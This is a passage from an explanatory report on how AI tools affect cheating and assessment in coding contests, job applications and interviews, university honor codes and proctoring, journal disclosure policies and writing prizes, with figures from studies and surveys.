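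### Finals in a room, and contests that admit AI

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, and the university contest ICPC hold their main events on site. Staff search the contestants, who then work on a local network with no internet access. Pan and colleagues suggest that online platforms compare entrants' online results with their results at events like these. Nerves may explain one poor result on site, but a large gap over several events would be hard to explain that way. Organisers can't use this check on the many online entrants who never reach an on-site event.

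Organisers also can't keep AI out by setting harder problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, under the same time, internet and submission limits as the human contestants, the best of whom scored 498.27. At AtCoder's 2026 World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

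In the AtCoder match, an AI system competed openly in an exhibition alongside the finalists, and any person who beat it and came first would receive a special prize. AtCoder plans a "Human Only" division and a "With AI" division for its long heuristic contests. This will let people who want to use AI compete honestly, but the human division will still need checks, and some people may value a win there more because AI makes the problems easy.

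AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with the same credit limit for everyone, which would remove the advantage of paying for a better model. AtCoder would still have to stop people from using a second AI system.

### When a cover letter stops meaning anything

Hiring usually begins with a written application, which employers have long treated as a sign of effort. Suppose a letter tailored to one job raises an applicant's expected pay by $10. Writing it takes $6 worth of effort for a skilled worker, who understands the task quickly, and $14 worth for a less skilled worker. Only the skilled worker will write one, so the letter is evidence of skill even if its contents don't demonstrate any. Economists call this costly signalling. If AI reduces the effort to almost nothing for both workers, both will send a tailored letter and the employer can't tell them apart.

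Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application contained a short proposal and a price. They had an AI model grade the proposals on nine points, including whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the goal. They measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the job and the application.

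Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Better-tailored proposals also took more effort and predicted that the worker would finish the job. After ChatGPT, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

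To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Skilled workers tended to charge slightly more, so they lost out when employers could compare little except price.

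These results come from a simulation that assumes letters tell employers nothing and that nothing replaces them. Nobody observed employers making those changes. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, found that employers had begun to rely more on applicants' past work on the site. It found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed, though it followed the AI writing tool for only six months.

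The two studies are easier to reconcile on hiring than on wages. A matching rate measures how many jobs get filled, so it can stay the same while weaker workers fill more of them. Even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. But relying on past work puts newcomers at a disadvantage. After ChatGPT's release, about a fifth of applications came from people who had not yet been hired on the site, and a good letter used to be one of the few ways they could stand out.

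A text detector wouldn't solve this problem for employers. Freelancer.com itself offers the AI writing tool, so applicants break no rule by using it. Employers want to know whether an applicant can code, and they would learn more about that from a small paid task than from proof that the applicant wrote 100 words unaided.

### Take-home tests

Many employers ask programmers to complete a task at home. Anthropic's performance engineering team, which makes AI software run faster, has used such a test since early 2024, and more than 1,000 candidates have taken it. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, the engineer who designed the test, explains why he had to keep replacing it.

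Candidates had four hours to speed up a program for an imaginary computer chip. They could use AI, as they would on the job, because the problem was too long for the models of the time to finish. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all candidates. Hume started the next version at the point where that model struggled and cut the time limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 passed in under an hour, and within two hours it matched the best score by a human, who had also used Claude heavily.

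Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He also considered passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be far ahead of them, so their best strategy might be to let Claude do the work and watch.

His first replacement failed because it resembled a problem that many engineers had already written about, and Claude solved it. The version he kept consists of puzzles for a tiny, deliberately strange set of computer instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and his colleagues could still outperform the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work fairly well. The new test doesn't resemble the job, though, and that resemblance was why the original worked. Newer models have since come out, and a test built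 around one model's weaknesses may not last long.

### What does a test that allows AI certify?

If candidates may use AI, their scores measure the person and the system together. Suppose an AI system working alone scores 80. A candidate who submits its answer unchanged gets 80, and so does one who spends two hours checking it and finds nothing to improve. The employer can learn about a candidate's own contribution only from how far their score differs from 80. If almost nobody beats 80, the test mainly shows who had access to the system.

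Employers can give every candidate the same AI tools and choose tasks in which the AI's first answer isn't good enough. They can then grade how the candidate found an error, chose between two designs or decided what to test. In Hume's puzzles, candidates have to decide whether to build their own debugging tools or have an AI system build them, and that judgement counts towards the result. He finds it harder to test other work that now takes up much of Anthropic engineers' time, namely fixing difficult bugs, designing systems and checking that software is correct, because an outsider needs a lot of background to attempt it.

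A test that allows AI can give good evidence that someone will be productive with AI tools. It doesn't show that the candidate could write the program without them, which matters if the job includes spotting the AI's mistakes. It also doesn't verify the candidate's identity, because someone else could take the test for them, with or without AI.

A follow-up conversation helps with both gaps. At Purdue, Dickey asks students to explain their submitted code, reproduce important parts of it and describe where they got stuck. An employer could also change one requirement and watch the candidate adapt the program. These interviews take a lot of staff time, but an employer needs them only for the few people it might hire.

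### Live interviews

Anthropic's rules are stricter once an interviewer is present. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* lets applicants prepare for interviews with AI but forbids using it during them, unless the company says otherwise. The restriction is necessary because AI can solve the interview questions. Hume wrote one live question to test problem-solving rather than knowledge, and two successive Claude models solved its two parts. The team still uses it because the team's other live questions are no harder for AI.

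Video interviews miss the same things as remote proctoring. Slow or oddly polished answers are weak evidence of hidden help, since a nervous candidate may pause and a well-prepared one may sound rehearsed. Follow-up questions make hidden help less useful, though a fast AI system can answer those too.

False identity is a separate problem. One person may take the interview and another turn up for work, or the same stand-in may complete every remote stage. Comparing the stages would reveal a change of person but not a stand-in who completed them all. The Duolingo researchers' typing model recognised most pairs of tests by the same person, but an employer using this method would have to collect biometric data from every applicant.

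Estimates of how common either kind of cheating is depend heavily on the method used. Confirmed cases give a minimum, because they leave out cheaters who weren't caught. Surveys rely on people admitting that they cheated. A forecast from a company that sells identity checks is weaker evidence than both, because it is a prediction rather than a measurement and the company profits if employers believe it.

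An in-person final round removes much of the uncertainty, because staff can check identity documents and control the room, as in a test centre. The employer can also give the candidate a problem similar to the take-home one and compare the two performances. Travel is again the main burden, which employers can reduce by paying for the journey and inviting only likely hires.

### Rejected by a score nobody mentions

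A student accused of using AI usually learns what the accusation is, but a job applicant may get only a standard rejection email. The applicant can't appeal a detector score without knowing that the employer used a detector.

Employers have a growing reason to filter applications automatically. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications for each coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. But text detectors are weakest on short answers. In Jabarian and Imas' test, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of very short reviews as AI-written. At that rate, an employer that screened 900 honest answers would reject about 18 people for using AI when they hadn't. The employer would probably still fill the job, so it would have little reason to notice the errors.

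A detector tends to repeat its mistakes on one person's style, so every employer that uses it may reject the same applicant without explanation.

Employers can avoid most of this harm by saying in the job advertisement which uses of AI they allow and whether they run a detector. They could give flagged applicants a short supervised task instead of rejecting them, and if they do reject someone because of a flag, they could say so and provide a contact. An employer that insists on filtering by detector score could still advance a random sample of flagged applicants to the next stage to find out how many can do the work.

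## Do honor codes and signed declarations reduce AI use?

Most organisations rely at least partly on people's word, but they ask for it in different ways. Under a community honor code, students promise to be honest and to report classmates who aren't, and teachers traditionally leave the exam room. An honesty oath is a promise a person makes just before a task. On a disclosure form, people state whether and how they used AI, usually when they submit their work.

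A simple model shows how each of these might work. Someone cheats if:

g > p × s + m

Here g is what a person gains by cheating, p is the chance of getting caught, s is the harm the penalty would do them, and m is the discomfort of breaking the rule. An honor code is supposed to raise m, because students come to see honesty as normal among their peers. It should also raise p, because everyone in the room is a possible witness. An oath raises m for a while by reminding people of their own standards when they are tempted. A disclosure form mainly raises s, because the organisation can later punish a false statement as well as the forbidden AI use.

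Heavier penalties deter little AI use if hardly anyone is caught. If the chance of being caught is 1% and the penalty counts as 100, the expected penalty is 1, and doubling the penalty only raises it to 2. Where AI use is nearly undetectable, an honor code or signed declaration has to work mostly through conscience.

### Campuses with honor codes

The best-known evidence for honor codes comes from surveys by the researcher Donald McCabe and his colleagues. In 1993 McCabe and Linda Treviño published results from about 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and universities, some with honor codes and some without. Students at those with codes admitted to less cheating. In McCabe's later summaries, serious cheating on tests was typically a third to a half lower on campuses with codes.

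The difference may not be due to the codes. Colleges with traditional codes tended to be small, private and selective, and people who care about honor may be more likely to apply to them. Students who have signed a pledge may also be less willing to admit that they broke it, even in an anonymous survey. McCabe and Treviño found that students' own cheating was most closely associated with how much they thought their peers cheated. This fits the idea that codes work through norms, but people who cheat may also tell themselves that everyone does.

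These surveys also predate chatbots. In the 1990s a student could notice a classmate copying from a neighbour or unfolding a page of notes, but a phone under the desk is harder to spot.

### Oaths before a task

Researchers can assign oaths at random, which avoids the selection problem. The most famous result from such experiments turned out to be false. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and a field test in which a car insurer's customers reported their mileage. Several governments and companies took an interest because moving a signature line costs nothing.

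In 2020 the same researchers, with a new lead author, published six more experiments, including a direct replication with 1,235 people. Signing at the top made no difference. A year later the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. All of these studies compared two places to sign, so they give an exam board no reason to move its signature line, but they don't show whether a signature is better than none.

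A much larger experiment did include people who took no oath. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) had 21,506 British and American participants play an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. They tested 21 oaths that 44 expert researchers had proposed and selected. Ten significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

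If none of the oaths had worked, chance would normally have produced about one significant result, so it can't explain the ten that were found. Some of the other 11 oaths may also have worked, because with roughly 980 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points.

The wording of an honesty pledge matters, but nobody has a reliable rule for choosing it. Neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though the experts did somewhat better, according to VSE's *Management summary Research Study "Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths"*. A university that writes its own pledge therefore can't assume its wording will be effective.

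The Psychologist reports that the researchers call oaths a cost-effective, low-key way to curb dishonesty. That seems fair for a short task with small stakes, but participants in the tax game faced temptation within minutes of taking the oath, whereas a student may be tempted to use a chatbot months after signing a pledge. Neither the tax game nor the signature experiments tested whether a promise keeps anyone from using AI.

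### AI use under an honor code

Princeton University has had an honor code since 1893, and its student newspaper asks graduating students each year whether they have used AI systems such as ChatGPT. The figures come from The Daily Princetonian's *Academics* for the class of 2026 and, for the class of 2025, from Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*:

| Degree | Used AI when not allowed, class of 2025 | Used AI when not allowed, class of 2026 | Used AI when allowed, class of 2026 |
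|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 37% | 46% | Over 90% |
| Bachelor of Arts | 25% | 27% | Over 80% |

Far fewer students used AI when a course banned it, so the rules probably have some effect. The survey can't separate the honor code's effect from that of an ordinary ban, because it had no comparison group without a code. The figures also count anyone who broke a ban even once and rely on students to admit it.

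In the class of 2026, 24.8% said they had cheated in violation of the Honor Code, but at least 27% must have used AI when it was banned, since that was the lower of the two groups' rates. If the same people answered both questions, some broke an AI rule without counting it as cheating under the code. They may have thought the AI use was too minor to matter, or they may have known that Princeton's Honor Committee, the student group that judges violations, handles only in-class exams, while a separate committee handles essays and take-home exams. Either way, a promise "not to cheat" doesn't stop people from using AI in ways they don't regard as cheating.

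The survey's results on peer enforcement are even less encouraging. Among respondents, 46.8% knew of a violation and chose not to report it, while less than 1% had reported anyone. So at most about one in 50 of those who knew of a violation had reported one.

Dishonesty under honor codes extends beyond AI use. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 Harvard Crimson survey in which 47% of 850 Harvard seniors said they had cheated. It also notes that reported misconduct at Ohio State University rose by 57% between 2014 and 2018, before ChatGPT was released.

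### Why Princeton and Stanford brought in proctors

Princeton's faculty voted on May 11, 2026, with one member opposed, to supervise all in-class exams for the first time since 1893 (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). The rule took effect on July 1.

Two Princeton deans, Jarrett and Gordin (2026), made the case for the change in their proposal, *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*. Students and professors had told the college that they thought cheating in exams was now widespread. AI on small devices made cheating easier to do and harder for classmates to see. Students had become afraid to report each other openly in case they were shamed on social media, and the Honor Committee struggled to follow up anonymous reports. Princeton had also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones, partly because of AI, so more depended on exams taken with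 no teacher in the room.

The proposal describes perceptions of cheating but gives no measured rate. There is some other evidence of an increase. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that the number of students found responsible for using unauthorised material in in-person exams had doubled, though cases remained rare. AACRAO, an association of university registrars, quoted Princeton professor Kim Lane Scheppele as saying that much of the demand came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the code.

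Princeton kept most of its honor system. Students still sign the pledge, and the Honor Committee still hears the cases. The proctors write down anything suspicious without interfering during the exam, then give evidence to the committee like any other witness. In the model's terms, Princeton is trying to raise p without giving up whatever the pledge adds to m. The change doesn't cover essays or problem sets.

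Stanford University had also barred proctors and expected students to report each other. It began a pilot of supervised exams in 2024, and its Faculty Senate voted unanimously in April 2026 to permit them across the university. According to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the group behind the pilot, said the old system placed "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to either cheat to keep up or report their peers. In an earlier debate, recorded in Stanford University's *Faculty Senate approves changes to Honor Code, Judicial Charter*, professor Richard Taylor argued that the existing mechanisms couldn't ensure integrity.

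The evidence Stanford presented from the pilot was comments from instructors and students, who mostly liked it. These comments support the claim about the burden on students, but they don't show how much cheating the proctors prevented. Since September 1, instructors have been free to choose whether to supervise exams, according to Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring*. Departments are supposed to treat every section of a course alike, since cheating could otherwise be easier for students in unsupervised sections.

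### How often people fail to declare AI use

Disclosure forms have worked poorly so far. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals it covered had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. The researchers also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use.

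Many of those papers involved no AI, so 0.1% is not the share of AI users who owned up. But even if only one paper in ten had used AI, about 99% of the users would have kept quiet. (A search of published papers also misses anything that authors told the editors in private.)

The American Association for Cancer Research got a higher disclosure rate when it asked authors directly. It ran Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its journals in 2024 and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts. Fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the association required them to. A compulsory question on the submission form seems to work better than a policy on a web page, but most authors who used AI still didn't answer it truthfully.

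In a 2024 study at King's Business School in London, Gonsalves found that as many as 74% of students did not comply with a compulsory AI declaration. Their reasons included fear of the consequences and uncertainty about what they had to declare.

Students have reason to fear that declaring AI use will lower their marks, since readers may mark down work they suspect is AI-written, as admissions officers did in Isley and colleagues' study. Even declaring that a chatbot improved the grammar invites this suspicion, and a student who says nothing will probably never be questioned. An organisation can reduce the risk by withholding declarations from markers until they have finished marking.

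### Prizes that allow declared AI use

If entrants may use AI, they have less reason to hide it. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, a prize for very short science fiction run by the newspaper publisher Nikkei, has accepted AI-made stories since it began in 2013. In its rules, Nikkei asks non-human entrants to name a guardian or agent the organisers can contact.

For most of that time AI entries were rare. In the 13th round, which ended in February 2026, the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-created, up from 93 of 1,657 (6%) a year earlier, according to Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026). Other entries rose only from 1,564 to 1,616, so AI-assisted stories account for almost 90% of the growth. Nikkei doesn't say how the organisers identified the 491. If they relied on entrants' declarations, the true number could be higher.

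Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI, but in very different ways. Yu reports that the grand prize winner apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Another winner, Rino Takinouchi, started from material ChatGPT had produced, corrected its muddled logic, and added a new ending. A yes-or-no declaration of AI use would put both writers in the same category.

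On November 30 the organisers announced that the award's 14th round, with 2,725 entries still to be judged, will be its last. They said the prize had largely fulfilled its original purpose (Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」今期で終了のお知らせ* (2026)). Nozomi Ōmori, a critic who used to help judge it, suspects that the growth in AI entries was one of the reasons, according to TechnoEdge's *日経「星新一賞」が第14回で終了へ、AI作品も受け付けた理系文学賞に幕* (2026). That is a guess, but permitting AI use does not reduce the number of stories judges have to read.

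A science fiction contest in China's Jiangsu province had a separate AI track in 2026. Entrants had to report how they had used AI, and compliance with the AI rules counted for 10 of the 100 marks. The organisers told the Yangtse Evening Post (2026) that they relied mainly on honest declarations because no detection method was perfect. Several judges also read each story, and the organisers rejected entries that seemed wholly AI-generated and were also hollow or formulaic. A well-written chatbot story with a false report could presumably have got through.

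South Korean newspapers have not settled on a common rule for AI use in their annual contests for new writers. Some now restrict AI-assisted entries, while others ask entrants to disclose the purpose and extent of the help (Segye Ilbo, 2026), so a writer who enters several contests may have to follow different rules.

### Does honesty become a handicap?

The main objection to relying on people's word is that it rewards those who break it. Suppose 100 equally good writers compete for ten prizes, 30 of them secretly use AI, and each cheat is three times as likely to win as an honest writer. An honest writer then has a 6.3% chance of a prize instead of 10%, and a cheat has a 19% chance.

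If a pledge persuades half of the cheats to stop, an honest writer's chance rises to 7.7%, which helps everyone who was already honest. But the 15 people it persuaded fall from a 19% chance to 7.7%, while the 15 who ignored it rise to 23%. The more people the pledge persuades, the more the remaining cheats gain, and the people who lose are those who stopped out of conscience. Poehlmann described this choice at Stanford.

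Defenders of honor systems argue that supervision is itself harmful. In a survey of 806 Princeton students, 50.1% favored proctoring and 44.9% opposed it. Opponents thought students should behave honorably and the faculty should trust them. A 1958 graduate wrote to the alumni magazine that he used to feel "a tiny surge of pride" when he signed the pledge. Oberlin College in Ohio also changed its code in 2026 to let professors supervise tests, and a student criticized the decision in the college newspaper.

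Nobody has measured how much trust these colleges lose by adding proctors, so the loss is hard to weigh against the cheating. The argument from trust also depends on there still being trust to lose, and there may not be much when almost half of the seniors have seen someone break the code and not reported it. The argument is stronger at a small college where students do report each other.

Another argument for declarations is that they make later penalties fair. AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher, gave the top prize in its 2025 fantasy contest to a novel that turned out to be mostly AI-written. It then changed its rules to ban such works and cancelled the winner's book and manga deals, according to Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*. If the publisher had asked every entrant about AI at the start, the author would have known what was at stake or would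 have had to lie.

A signed declaration doesn't make forbidden AI use any easier to prove, because an organiser needs the same evidence to show that the declaration is false. It does remove the excuse of not knowing the rule, but only if its questions are specific. For example, an arts award at United Arab Emirates University asks entrants to disclose any AI use in developing ideas, in production or in final editing. If an entrant denies using AI for ideas, the judges can compare that specific claim with drafts or chat records.

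VG+'s *月の暮らしコンテスト* (2026), a Japanese contest for stories about life on the moon, goes further by telling entrants to keep records of any AI use. It warns that those who can't produce or explain the records on request may be disqualified. This gives entrants fair notice, but someone who claims to have used no AI has no records to show.

Contest organisers can back up declarations with less checking than universities need. A student gains from every essay that a chatbot improves, so a university would have to check a large share of essays to deter cheating. A writer who cheats in a contest gains only by winning. If the organisers examine every likely winner's drafts and catch half of the false declarations, cheating loses half of its expected reward, even with thousands of other entries unchecked.
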